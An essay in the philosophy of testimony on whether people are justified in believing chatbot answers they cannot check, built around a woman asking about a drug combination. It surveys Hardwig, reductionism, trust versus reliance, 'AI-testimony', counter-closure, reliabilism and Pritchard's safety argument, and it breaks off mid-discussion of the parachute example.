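# Relying on AI chatbots for knowledge: justified trust and belief in answers that are hard to check

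## What it means to know something through someone else

Epistemic dependence is holding a belief based on grounds that someone or something else has and the believer lacks. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places comes this way, through teachers, books, newspapers, doctors and friends. Philosophers have long asked when such dependence is reasonable. Since ChatGPT's public release in 2022, people have also been taking more of their questions to chatbots, computer programs that reply in ordinary written language.

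A woman with a prescription for one medicine buys another over the counter and asks a chatbot whether she may take both on the same day. The reply is yes, with a sentence about how the body breaks each of them down and some advice about timing. She takes both. She has run no trials and read no pharmacology, and she could not describe what a dangerous interaction between the two would look like. Even if the reply is true, it is not obvious that she knows the medicines are safe to take together, though she may have been reasonable to believe the reply even if it is false.

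### How a chatbot answers, and how many people ask

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which its developers train on an enormous amount of text. The model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts its internal numbers to make the true continuation more probable. The trained model can plausibly continue almost any text, including a question with an answer. Human raters or other programs then score sample answers, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In mathematics and similar fields, the score can depend on whether the answer is correct. When the woman asks her question, the model produces its reply one fragment at a time, each depending on her words and the reply so far. Often the chatbot also searches the web and adds the text of the pages it finds to the model's input. The model can produce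 a reply even if no competent person has considered these two medicines together and reached a verdict. The text behind the reply may well contain such verdicts, but the user can seldom tell which of them, if any, shaped it.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults, conducted in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots and 24% did so daily. In August 2024, when Pew asked people whether they had ever used one, 33% said they had. Searching for information was the most common use in 2026, at 42% of all adults and 86% of chatbot users. A fifth of adults used chatbots for medical advice and 13% for news. These figures exclude the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, which 60% of adults read.

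In a later and more detailed survey on health, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 whether they had used a chatbot for any of eight health-related reasons, and 34% had. The woman's question would fall under information about treatments, which 22% chose. The difference between the 34% and the earlier fifth does not measure growth, because the two surveys worded their questions differently. Among people who used chatbots for health, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful and another 48% found it somewhat helpful. Doctors are still the more common source. In a February poll by the health research organisation KFF, reported by PBS, about 8 in 10 adults had sought health information from a professional in the past year and about 3 in 10 from AI tools.

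### Believing on an expert's grounds

Suppose the woman had asked a pharmacist instead. Philosophers still return to the argument Hardwig (1985) made about such cases in *Epistemic Dependence*. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat is premature ventricular contraction, but he has evidence for neither. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. So either many of his beliefs are irrational, or a person can have a good reason to believe something without having evidence that it is true. Hardwig argues for the second option. In his view, if a layperson has good reasons to think that an expert has good reasons to believe something, then the layperson has good reasons to believe it too.

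The woman's reasons are odd because they are evidence about the pharmacist, not about the two medicines. The licence on the wall takes years of training to get, so it is evidence that the pharmacist knows her trade. Hardwig points out that the case for a claim gets no stronger when one person discovers that another has evidence for it, because the evidence already existed. He also points out that a chain of appeals to authority has to end with somebody who has the evidence. The pharmacist probably relies on a reference work, and its compilers on trials and case reports. If nobody at the end of the chain had looked into the matter, the chain would provide no support.

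One might object that learning what a good pharmacist thinks makes it more probable that the combination is safe, and that this is all anyone means by evidence. Hardwig concedes in a footnote that the answer depends on how one defines the word. He needs only the claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's, which is true under either definition.

On this account, B may be very ignorant. She need not have made the inquiry herself or be capable of making it, and she may be unable to judge the expert's evidence or even understand it. Hardwig argues that it would be absurd to count beliefs as rational only when people have the evidence themselves. A complex culture holds far more knowledge relevant to a person's beliefs than that person could ever learn, so people would become less rational as their culture's knowledge grew. He concludes that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself,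 though he expects some readers to resist this. For example, a patient who faces conflicting medical opinions should not read up a little and make her own diagnosis, because even a lesser expert's opinion will be better than hers.

A layperson can still protect herself by asking whether the expert is lying, has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to outsiders than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself and will eventually discover that a colleague is biased. When the best experts disagree, the layperson should suspend judgment if she can.

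Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, which reports how readily a beam of light produces short-lived subatomic particles called charmed particles. Making and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps another 50. Five groups then measured 300,000 interesting events to isolate 47. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have made the revisions to theory that the result might demand. If anybody knows the result, either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the group knows it and no single member does. Hardwig leaves that choice to his readers, but he is not attracted to the remaining option, that such research never yields knowledge.

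Kappel (2014), in *Believing on Trust*, observes that trust hardly enters into this argument, since good reasons for believing that someone else has good reasons look more like a chain of justified beliefs. Trust became central in a second paper by Hardwig, from 1991, which Kappel reconstructs. Hardwig argued there that scientists often cannot establish that a colleague in a distant specialty is reliable. Self-interest does not guarantee honesty, because fraud is discovered too rarely and any two researchers deal with each other too few times, and the official safeguards are not enough to make up for this. So science depends on trust, "including trust in the character of its members". The trust also has to be deserved. Unless the colleague is truthful and conscientious as well as competent, her word gives no good reason to believe anything, even if her listeners think it does.

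Kappel reports that other philosophers, including Jonathan Adler and Alvin Goldman, think Hardwig is too pessimistic and that scientists have more evidence about each other than he allows. *An Ecology of Epistemic Authority* (2012) raises a different objection. It compares trust among scientists with a case in which an unaccountable institution imposes knowledge from above, and argues that Hardwig's account fits democratic life less well than many have assumed.

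The pharmacist's character matters in practice to the woman at the counter, because a conscientious pharmacist who did not know about this combination would tell her so or look it up. It is much less clear what in a chatbot would play that role.

### Whether acceptance needs reasons

Hardwig's formula relies on good reasons but does not specify what they must be, or whether a hearer always needs them. Philosophers have long disputed these questions in work on testimony, which for them means any statement that gives a hearer something to believe, in court or out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes two main camps. Reductionists, who go back at least to David Hume, require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the speaker's testimony reliable. Those reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony, and the hearer must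 not know anything that counts decisively against the speaker. Non-reductionists, who go back to Thomas Reid, keep only the last condition, so hearers may believe a speaker unless they have reason for doubt.

Some reductionists want reasons for thinking that testimony in general is reliable, but it is hard to see how anyone could get them. To check Alice's word one asks Bill, to check Bill's one asks Carly, and eventually one has to rely on Alice again. Nobody has time to confirm a fair sample of history, medicine and biology in person. The reliability of testimony also varies by subject. People are excellent sources on which music they like and often poor ones on politics, so an average over both would be no guide to either. The same applies to chatbots, so a long run of good recipes from a chatbot is little evidence that its answers about medicines are reliable.

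Other reductionists require only reasons to think that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. A man's friends can meet that requirement when he says he has a new puppy, because they have been able to visit and see his earlier ones. But the requirement still seems to exclude too much. Three-year-olds learn from their parents without having had a chance to establish that their parents are reliable. A traveller in a foreign city who asks a passer-by where her hotel is, and hears that it is three blocks down the road, seems entitled to believe him even though she knows almost nothing about him. Some philosophers add, citing social psychology, that people are bad at spotting false testimony, so the reasons reductionists require would be rare. Others read the evidence the opposite way.

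The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it permits gullibility. Someone reading an anonymous blog may have no reason to doubt its claims, but no reason to believe them either. In a stranger example from Jennifer Lackey, aliens drop a notebook written in what looks like English, and it seems to report that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. Nothing counts against the report, so non-reductionism permits believing it, yet doing so seems irrational. The problem is mainly that nobody knows how such authors behave, and less that this author is suspect.

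Several positions lie in between. Some non-reductionists require the hearer to stay alert to signs of error. Some philosophers require adults, but not children, to have reasons. Others require only enough reason to make acceptance not irrational, provided that the speaker is in fact reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Hardwig as a non-reductionist, which is a little surprising because his formula requires good reasons. This is probably because he lets those reasons come from other people, as when a family doctor recommends a cardiologist, while a reductionist thinks the chain of recommendations must end in something the hearer has found out for herself.

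The choice of theory affects whether the woman is justified in accepting the chatbot's reply about the two medicines. A non-reductionist could say she may accept it by default until she has reason to doubt it, but only if that default covers chatbots, which depends on whether a chatbot can testify at all. Reid defended the default by arguing that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe each other. A more modest reductionist would ask what evidence she has that this chatbot is reliable on questions of this type. "It is usually right" would be a good answer if she had some way of knowing it.

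### Trust and reliance

A person can rely on a source without trusting it. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) gives the example of a local shop where someone has poisoned some of the food. People with nowhere else to go keep buying there. They may count on the new security guards to frighten off the poisoner, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits. This is reliance, but to trust the shopkeeper, in Baier's sense, they would have to rely on his good will toward them. Someone who trusts can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

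Philosophers disagree about whether trust depends on good will, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* collects the alternatives. Katherine Hawley explains trust in terms of commitment instead. If a colleague always happens to bring too much lunch, someone who eats her leftovers is relying on her but can't complain when she brings less. If the two have an understanding about it, a complaint is justified. Karen Jones holds that people can trust only things with wills and merely rely on machinery, but her statement that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" leaves room for trust in artificial agents. Paul Faulkner distinguishes predictive trust from affective trust. Predictive trust is relying on the other party and believing they will come through, and its failure disappoints. Affective trust adds the expectation that they ought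 to come through and will do so for that reason, and only its failure amounts to betrayal.

A pharmacist who knew of a danger and kept quiet to make a sale would betray her customer. If the chatbot's reply is wrong, the woman may have a grievance against the company that sells it, but it is hard to see why she should feel more than disappointment toward the program itself, unless one already believes that it has something like a will or can make commitments. Predictive trust doesn't require a will or commitments, only that she rely on the chatbot and believe it will answer correctly. That belief is the part of trust in question in her case.

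### Trustworthiness, grounds and belief

Whether the chatbot is trustworthy on questions like hers is a fact about the chatbot. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, writes that in testimony a person is trustworthy when sincere and knowledgeable about the matter. It is awkward to call a program sincere or knowledgeable, but we can at least require that its answers to such questions be nearly always true. The woman may or may not have grounds for thinking the chatbot trustworthy. She might have compared its earlier replies with the leaflets in the boxes, or seen a published test of chatbots on drug interactions. Whether she believes it is trustworthy is a separate fact, about her state of mind, and her belief may not match her grounds.

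A person can have grounds for trusting a source that does not deserve trust. Hardwig grants, for example, that a false claim to expertise can fool a careful person. In a footnote, he also distinguishes merely believing that an expert has good reasons from having good reasons for that belief.

Using a source also does not prove that the user thinks highly of it. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), an earlier Pew survey, found that Americans see health care providers as more accurate than other sources. Of the people who get health information from providers, 65% call it extremely or very accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *US adults still turn to providers for accurate health information*. The figure for chatbots was 18%, although nearly half found them very convenient, according to the trade publication Healthcare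 Dive. Many people therefore use chatbots without professing much trust in them. But a rating of chatbots in general does not show how people treat a particular reply. Someone who gives them a middling score may still take tablets on a chatbot's advice without questioning it.

The risk is that someone keeps believing a source is trustworthy after losing the grounds for that belief. Suppose that for the first few weeks the woman checked every reply against the leaflet and found no mistakes. That gave her some grounds for trusting the chatbot, at least for common medicines. Then she stopped checking, her questions moved on to rarer drugs and to doses for her child, and the company replaced the model behind the familiar name. She stayed just as confident, without ever deciding to accept weaker grounds, even though her old checks had less and less to do with what she was now asking.

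All of this can be true even if the chatbot is reliable. Suppose the new model is right on 99 of every 100 such questions, including those about rare drugs. Her belief that it is trustworthy is then true, but she doesn't know the figure and would be just as confident if it were 70. If the model got worse, someone who still compared an occasional reply with a leaflet might notice, but she would have no chance of noticing until a wrong answer did some harm.

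The same gap can exist for a single claim. Kappel uses the term "trust-based super-credence" for cases where a person's evidence warrants confidence *m* in a claim, but she holds it with a higher confidence *n* because she trusts the source. Suppose everything the woman knows would warrant being 80% sure that the two medicines are safe together, but she is 98% sure because of the chatbot's reply. The extra 18 percentage points come from her trust in the chatbot.

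Kappel does not think this is always irrational. He draws on process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it reliably leads to true beliefs, even if the believer cannot show that it does. People rely on memory in this way without first checking how accurate it has been. Kappel argues that trust in a source can work similarly under three conditions: the source is in fact trustworthy, the trust is discriminating, meaning that it tends to settle on trustworthy sources, and the person gives it up when strong evidence of error appears. The social system around her may do the discriminating for her, much as licensing screens pharmacists for their customers.

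A reductionist would reply that she still isn't justified in believing the chatbot until she can give a reason to. In the story, the woman seems to fail by either standard, since she would have trusted a worse model just as readily and nobody else was screening the models for her. The two views differ on a milder case, in which somebody else screens the models well but she doesn't know about it.

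## Whether a chatbot's answer counts as testimony

Non-reductionists allow default acceptance only for testimony, and on the usual view only persons testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three conditions behind that view: a testifier must intend to inform, be answerable for what she tells people, and be someone they can trust. Many philosophers would add that she must believe or know what she tells them.

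### What a testifier has to be

The pharmacist meets these conditions. She believes the medicines are safe together, she says so because her customer wants to know, and if she is wrong, people can ask her why she said it and think less of her. A chatbot seems to meet none of these conditions, but philosophers dispute which ones matter.

The requirement that a speaker intend to testify is probably the easiest to give up. Sylvia Plath did not directly intend anyone to read her diaries, yet people still learn things from them. Lackey, who gives this example, counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or if a hearer reasonably takes it to convey some. A chatbot's reply seems able to qualify in the second way, but Lackey also holds that testimonial beliefs come from persons, with their desires, goals and motives. Elizabeth Fricker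 likewise calls automated train announcements "fake testimony", but she grants that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated has as good a basis as before for believing the departure times.

*El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* (Álvarez and Espinosa, 2024) recounts Bernard Williams's 1973 argument that machines can assert things only in a metaphorical sense because they cannot be insincere. A person who believes that the medicines are safe can say that they are not without malfunctioning, but if a machine's output departs from the internal state that normally produces it, Williams thought, the machine has broken down. Billy Wheeler has proposed a similar test, under which a machine can testify if it can deceive or withhold information as the situation demands. Wheeler thought that some machines pass, but Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face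 Value*, doubted that the ChatGPT of the time did. The ability to deceive is not a reason to trust a machine's medical advice, and Wheeler separately requires a machine to be reliable before anyone may believe it.

The requirement that a testifier be answerable for what they say is harder to drop. Sanford Goldberg points out that when a computer gives false information, people blame the programmer or the way they used the program, but never the computer. This matters a great deal on the assurance view, which Angus Ross, Edward Hinchman and Richard Moran defend, because it holds that a speaker who tells someone that it is raining also takes responsibility for its being true, and that her taking responsibility is what gives the hearer a reason to believe it. If she was only guessing, he has a complaint even if she guessed right, because she had no basis for her guarantee. An article in The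 Conversation uses this example and concludes that ChatGPT can produce falsehoods but cannot lie, and that people may sometimes rely on it but should not trust it.

Chatbots still produce the language of responsibility. *beyond bullshit* records an exchange in which a user began by telling Microsoft Copilot that an earlier answer had been wrong and had cost them $130. Copilot apologised, said that the user's trust was important, and asked what the topic had been. The apology is not reassuring, because it came before the chatbot had any details of the mistake.

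But it is not obvious why a guarantee should make a claim more likely to be true. Liars give guarantees too, and assurance theorists themselves say that an assurance is not evidence. Álvarez and Espinosa look for an answer in Faulkner's affective trust. Social norms support the hearer's expectation of honesty, because people who betray it lose their reputation and many of the benefits that come with it. If this is right, human assurances are worth something largely because people who give false ones face these losses. A chatbot faces no comparable loss, although the company that makes it may.

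### Instruments that answer in sentences

If chatbots do not testify, people may learn from them as they learn from thermometers. *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (Freiman, 2023) discusses Ernest Sosa's account of learning from instruments. On this account, people need no argument for trusting their own eyes, but they need some rational basis for accepting what an instrument shows, such as a record of good results. A chatbot user would then need a similar basis for accepting the chatbot's answers.

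Freiman thinks the comparison between chatbots and instruments fails. Philosophers who write about instruments ask whether the light on a phone charger works and whether the user sees it properly, but they pay little attention to the content the light conveys, that the battery is full. With a chatbot, people take away the content of the answer. This objection seems to count more against the old examples than against classing chatbots as instruments. We can still ask how often a device's sentences are true, and someone asking about medicines would want to know that.

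Freiman also objects to calling a chatbot's answer testimony. Christopher Green holds that machines can testify, because a hearer may form a belief with the same content and standing, using the same abilities and having the same experience, whether it came from a machine or a person. Freiman objects that this would attribute intentions and responsibility to machines, but Green's criteria concern only the hearer and seem to attribute nothing to the machine. Another proposal treats a chatbot's reply as the group testimony of everyone whose writing went into the training data. Freiman's objection is stronger here, because those people did not intend to answer the woman's question and most of them had never heard of it.

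Freiman's solution in 2023 was a new category, "technology-based beliefs", for beliefs that people get in sentences from a source that is not human. A year later he proposed the term "AI-testimony". It builds on "quasi-testimony", a notion from earlier work with Boaz Miller, in which the two argued that machines could not understand puns or humour or cope with a question out of context. Those particular reasons have not aged well. AI-testimony has three conditions:

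- The output states a claim, or a person can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the claim and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved.
- Receiving it feels much like receiving the same message from a human.

A defibrillator's recorded instructions fail the second condition. A phone that reads out a text message from the owner's brother also fails it, because the message is the brother's testimony. Freiman assigns intention, trust and responsibility to the people and institutions behind the machine, but doesn't work out how these are divided among them.

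His full definition says that a person obtains knowledge by AI-testimony if an output meets these conditions and the claim is true. Taken literally, this makes knowledge too easy to obtain. If a chatbot in effect guessed at random about the two medicines and happened to be right, the woman would count as knowing that they are safe.

Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, gives a counterexample of the opposite sort. A student has several language models write an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union, picks one and submits it. The professor realizes this but still learns something about Soviet media from the essay. This looks like a typical case of learning from AI, yet Freiman's definition may exclude it because a human selected the output. Bell's larger complaint is that coining new terms doesn't answer any questions. If two AI systems disagree, a better name for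 their outputs won't help us decide between them.

Bell prefers to reason about an AI system as if it were a human testifier, much as scientists use one thing as a model for another. He adapts three conditions from the philosopher of science Mary Hesse. The machine must share observable features with a human testifier, those features must be what gives the human the property in question, and no known difference may break that connection in the machine's case. For example, a layperson choosing between two human experts can look at their track records, their interests and whether other experts agree with them. Bell thinks similar considerations apply to choosing between two AI systems, because none of the obvious differences between humans and machines interferes. He does not claim the method works for every question, and the third condition can be hard to meet.

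### Machines and the people who vouch for them

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think the missing responsibility cannot easily be set aside. They start from Robert Brandom's account of assertion, in which a speaker commits herself to a claim and its consequences, and other people may ask her to defend the claim. Someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper is also committed to the claims that it conducts electricity and is not aluminium. These commitments extend to action, so a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but shows no sign of grabbing a favourite toy and fleeing does not really grasp what the words mean.

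Asserting something is an act for which the speaker is responsible. Most people who write about the ethics of AI agree that machines cannot be responsible for what they do, and it follows that machines cannot assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output, taken by itself, gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything. Their own explanation of why machines cannot be responsible concerns remorse, punishment and the lack of an expressive body, but the argument works with any other explanation too.

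People who think they are relying on a machine are usually relying on a manufacturer, a regulator or a colleague who has vouched for it and accepted responsibility for it. The person who vouches must normally have some way of telling whether the machine works, and must have standing with others, for instance through a professional body or a record of sound judgment. She does not need to be able to explain how the machine works, and it may be enough that she has seen it give correct results over time. The community can later decide that she was wrong to vouch for it, just as judges can revise earlier decisions, so Sparrow and Flenady say that the gap can only be "plastered over".

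Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion may be stronger than their argument supports. Brandom discusses a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. The parrot asserts nothing, but he allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is there. The squawk therefore provides a reason, at least to someone who knows about the correlation. Sparrow and Flenady reply that the listener is responsible for the inference. That is fair, but it means a user who has carefully checked a chatbot can vouch for it herself, which is much what a reductionist would ask of her.

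The woman had stopped checking the chatbot's answers, so someone else, most naturally the company, would have to vouch for them. But a company has hardly vouched for a particular reply about two medicines when it publishes a warning like the one on OpenAI's website, quoted in The Conversation, that ChatGPT "may be inaccurate, untruthful, and otherwise misleading at times". Holding its engineers responsible for the reply may be unfair, since they never saw it and could not have predicted it. If a medicines regulator had tested the model on such questions and endorsed it, she would have better reason to trust its answers, at least if she knew about the endorsement.

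### What users take themselves to be doing

Iizuka thinks the debate focuses too much on the chatbot and too little on the user. Someone who reads in a chatbot's answer that she may take both medicines, and believes exactly that, is treating the chatbot as a testifier. By contrast, if someone has set his clock ten minutes fast, sees 1:55 and concludes it is 1:45, he is treating the clock as an instrument. People can also treat other people as instruments. In one possibly untrue story, the investor Joseph Kennedy heard a shoeshine boy recommend buying stocks and decided it was time to sell.

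Chatbot users correct for errors they have learned to expect. Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" into a Japanese word for losing a contest or a lawsuit. Someone who knows about this error can put in the right word and get a translation worth believing. This requires the source's errors to be consistent, just as a clock that is always ten minutes fast is useful but one that varies between five minutes slow and four hours fast is not.

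This describes skilled use of a chatbot well, and it is easier with chatbots than with people, because users can repeat a question with small changes and share the quirks they discover. It is less useful to the woman, because she knows of no pattern in the chatbot's errors about medicines, and any pattern she had noticed might have disappeared when the company replaced the model. Regarding the chatbot as a testifier does not justify her belief either, since on Iizuka's account it only determines which conditions the belief has to meet.

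In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) argues that chatbot output has no literal meaning. On mainstream theories, words get their meaning from a speaker's intentions, from conventions that the speaker follows and could have broken, or from the right causal connections to things in the world. Chatbots seem to lack all of these. People still treat the output as meaningful, which Mallory explains as make-believe rather than delusion. Text on a screen prompts a user to imagine that someone has told her something, much as a doll prompts a child to imagine a baby.

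Mallory's main example is ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him write it, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. He took this as evidence of delusion. Mallory finds that implausible, because a woman who believed she was talking to a new form of life would presumably have worried about switching it off at night. Mallory compares her instead to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

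Make-believe can still lead to knowledge. A pocket calculator doesn't know what numerals are, but its users treat the marks on its display as numerals and learn the right sums because the marks reliably match them. Similarly, the woman might imagine that the chatbot has told her something and come to genuinely believe that the medicines are safe. She must believe it, since she swallows the tablets. According to Mallory, whether she should believe it depends on the particular system, including its design and training data.

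Mallory argues that most users are engaged in make-believe, since the alternative would be delusion on an enormous scale. Whether they are is an empirical question, and his argument depends on there being few other possibilities. But many people may read the answer and act on it without any view, serious or playful, about what produced it. Mallory also concedes that some users truly believe they are talking to a person. Later work applies the idea of make-believe mostly to companionship. For example, Friend and Goffin's *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI* discusses chatbots that imitate concern for the user.

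### Learning from a source that knows nothing

Many philosophers think of testimony as passing on knowledge, which a speaker can do only if she has it. Baggio's *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems* examines the principle behind this view, called counter-closure. For testimony, it holds that if a hearer comes to know something by believing it solely because a speaker told her, then the speaker must know it too. By this principle, if a chatbot knows nothing, the woman cannot come to know from its testimony alone that the medicines are safe, however accurate it is.

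Lackey's best-known example is a counterexample to this principle. Stella, a schoolteacher, is a creationist who rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately from good sources. Her pupils believe what she tells them and seem to know it as a result, even though Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it. Baggio adds a similar case from Federica Malfatti, in which a teacher who denies climate change explains the science correctly because she thinks it is her duty to present what most scientists accept.

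A defender of the principle could say that the pupils learn from the textbooks and that Stella only passes the material on. Baggio, following Lackey, replies that another creationist might have written the textbooks, and that everyone would give Stella credit for the pupils' knowledge if she happened to believe the lesson. One could also deny that the pupils know anything, but a colleague who believed in evolution and gave the same lesson from the same sources would surely have given them knowledge, and it is hard to see why Stella's private opinion would change that.

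A similar problem faces the parallel principle that a person who knows something purely by inferring it from a premise must also know the premise. A man looks at his watch, concludes that it is exactly 2:58 and infers that he is not late for a meeting at seven. His premise is false, because it is 2:57, yet he knows that he isn't late. Baggio's explanation is that the man could easily fall back on the belief that it is about 2:58.

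The counterexamples seem convincing, but they don't refute a weaker principle, which requires only that someone at the start of the chain of testimony knows. Biologists know about evolution, even if Stella and her textbook's author reject it. Hardwig similarly said that chains of appeals to authority must end with somebody who has the evidence. The chatbot's reply might satisfy the weaker principle if it came from a pharmacologist's published verdict and if training a model counts as a link in such a chain. It would not satisfy the principle if no competent person had ever considered the two medicines together.

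Baggio therefore also needs a case in which the knowledge originates with the machine. In his example, a diagnostic program called HealthBot-X analyses the records of Tom, who has had unexplained pain and weakness for five years. It suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder that his doctors had missed, and recommends an antibody test. The doctors believe it and eventually confirm the diagnosis. But once the test has confirmed it, they no longer believe the diagnosis solely because of the program, so the principle does not apply. Baggio replies that they already had a basic understanding of Tom's condition before the test, but it seems more natural to say that they had a very good hypothesis. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is a better example of a machine that produced something no human knew beforehand, though few people would say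 that AlphaFold told them anything.

Baggio regards the teachers and the program as structurally alike because both lack the relevant belief. But Stella chose her sources, and her school could reprimand her for a careless lesson, so her case gives no reason to drop the answerability condition. A chatbot user could also escape counter-closure more simply by denying that chatbots testify, just as people learn the temperature from a thermometer even though it has no knowledge.

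### Whether the default carries over

Freiman calls the usual conditions for testimony anthropocentric, and Baggio warns that a definition that excludes machines begs the question against them. Baggio thinks answerability is the most serious obstacle, because some accounts of testimony already don't require intention or trust. He replies that norms can apply to a thing without guiding it. A doctor can ask whether a heart pumps blood, and whether it does so normally and reliably, without blaming the heart if it doesn't. One can similarly ask whether a medical program gives accurate information under normal conditions, and this might be all the answerability that testimony requires.

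The comparison shows that machines can be good or bad at their jobs. But so can thermometers, so the looser condition does little to separate testimony from instrument readings. It also leaves out the pharmacist's knowledge that other people will assess her, which gives her a reason to look up a combination she isn't sure about.

Calling a chatbot's replies testimony does not automatically extend the default for human speakers to them. Reid based that default on a natural human disposition to tell the truth, and Faulkner's norms work through reputation. Bell lists sincerity and exposure to the practical consequences of being wrong among the differences between human testifiers and AI systems. If the default depends on these, it fails Bell's third condition and does not transfer. A non-reductionist could reply that hearers don't need to know why people tend to be truthful, and that training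 might give a chatbot an equally strong tendency toward true answers. That would be a reasonable basis for extending the default, but only if the chatbot has that tendency for the kind of question someone is asking.

Adam Carter has given a more optimistic non-reductionist argument, which Iizuka reports and works out in numbers. Users do not believe everything they read, so they can filter a chatbot's answers. Let *a* be the probability that an answer is true, and *b* the probability that the user judges an answer correctly, believing it if it is true and ignoring it if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that an answer she believes is true is

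*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If a chatbot is right only 60% of the time and a user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the answers the user accepts are true. An unreliable source can therefore produce mostly true beliefs in a discerning user. Iizuka doubts that this can be assumed, because nobody had established that false answers from chatbots show the same signs as false statements from people. Users who unconsciously treat a chatbot as human may look for the wrong signs. The user must also be able to judge answers on the subject at hand. The woman knows no pharmacology, so her *b* is probably close to 50%. At exactly 50%, her judgment makes no difference, and her belief is only as likely to be true as the chatbot's answers are in general.

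## Whether a source that is usually right gives knowledge

Suppose the chatbot's replies about medicines are nearly always true. Some philosophers would say that this is enough to justify the woman's belief that her two medicines are safe to take together. Others would also require either that the reply could not easily have been wrong or that she has her own reasons for accepting it.

### Reliabilism

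According to process reliabilism, whether a belief is justified depends on how often the process that produced it leads to true beliefs. Kappel used this view to defend trust in sources that people have not checked. Hila (2024) recounts in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* that Alvin Goldman arrived at the view by asking what perception, memory, introspection and good reasoning have in common. All of them seem to justify beliefs, and the beliefs they produce are generally true.

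The believer does not have to know how the process works. Schneider's *Chatbot Epistemology* gives the example of a person who sees an espresso cup in her hand. Her eyesight is reliable, so she is justified in believing that the cup is there, although she probably couldn't explain how her visual system works. In another example, a deluded person gives invented directions to a coffeehouse on Union Street, where by chance a real one had opened the day before. His belief is true, but a reliabilist can explain why it isn't knowledge, since inventing directions almost never leads to the truth.

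For a reliabilist, the woman is justified if asking this chatbot about medicines and believing its replies nearly always leads to true beliefs, whether or not she has ever seen a test of it. Suppose two people ask the same question and see the same answer, but one is using a chatbot whose company has quietly installed a much worse model. Oddly, a reliabilist has to say that only one of them is justified, even though both did the same thing. Reliabilists generally accept this, since they would say the same about two people who trust their eyes when only one has good eyesight.

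Goldman's formula also doesn't specify how often a process must succeed. A success rate that would be fine for restaurant opening hours might be far too low for medicines.

### Pritchard's case for safety

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) grants that generative AI, which includes chatbots and image generators, is generally reliable. He argues that it is still untrustworthy and that trusting it cannot give knowledge.

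Pritchard considers trust in persons and trust in objects separately. To be trustworthy, a person who informs others must at least tell them what she believes to be true. A liar who accidentally tells the truth has still betrayed her listener. Pritchard thinks that even Lackey's creationist teacher is untrustworthy by this standard, although her pupils should rely on her lessons. The standard cannot apply to a chatbot, because in his view it imitates reasoning without understanding the language it produces, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve anything. He concedes in a footnote that some researchers dispute whether chatbots lack understanding. This dispute makes little difference to the woman's case, which involves only predictive trust.

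Pritchard argues that it is appropriate to rely on an object only if the outcome is safe, meaning that it could not easily fail to occur. A thrill seeker dangling from a penthouse balcony could easily fall to his death, because he only has to lose his grip, but he could not easily do so while watching television in the apartment. Similarly, a car that struggles to start every morning is not trustworthy, even if it has always started so far.

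His main example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but, because of a design flaw, nearly fails on every jump. He calls it reliable but unsafe, and says nobody should trust it. He adds that parachutists carry a reserve so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main parachute often fails.

On his account, knowledge also requires safety. A man who concludes from the long odds alone that his lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he doesn't know it, because he would be wrong if just a few balls had fallen differently. If he reads the result in a respected newspaper, he does know, because such newspapers take great care to print the right numbers.

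Chatbots sometimes hallucinate, presenting invented information as fact and even citing sources that do not exist. Pritchard infers that even their true answers could easily have been false, so someone who believes something only because a chatbot stated it does not know it. He leaves open that later kinds of AI could do better, and he allows that people can gain knowledge by using a chatbot if they combine its answers with independent support.

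### Testing the parachute and the lottery ticket

The parachute poorly illustrates the difference between safety and reliability, because a 1% chance of death is reason enough to refuse it. Someone who made 100 jumps with such parachutes would have a 63% chance of at least one failure. The reserve also improves the odds, since two parachutes that each fail independently once in 100 jumps will both fail only once in 10,000.

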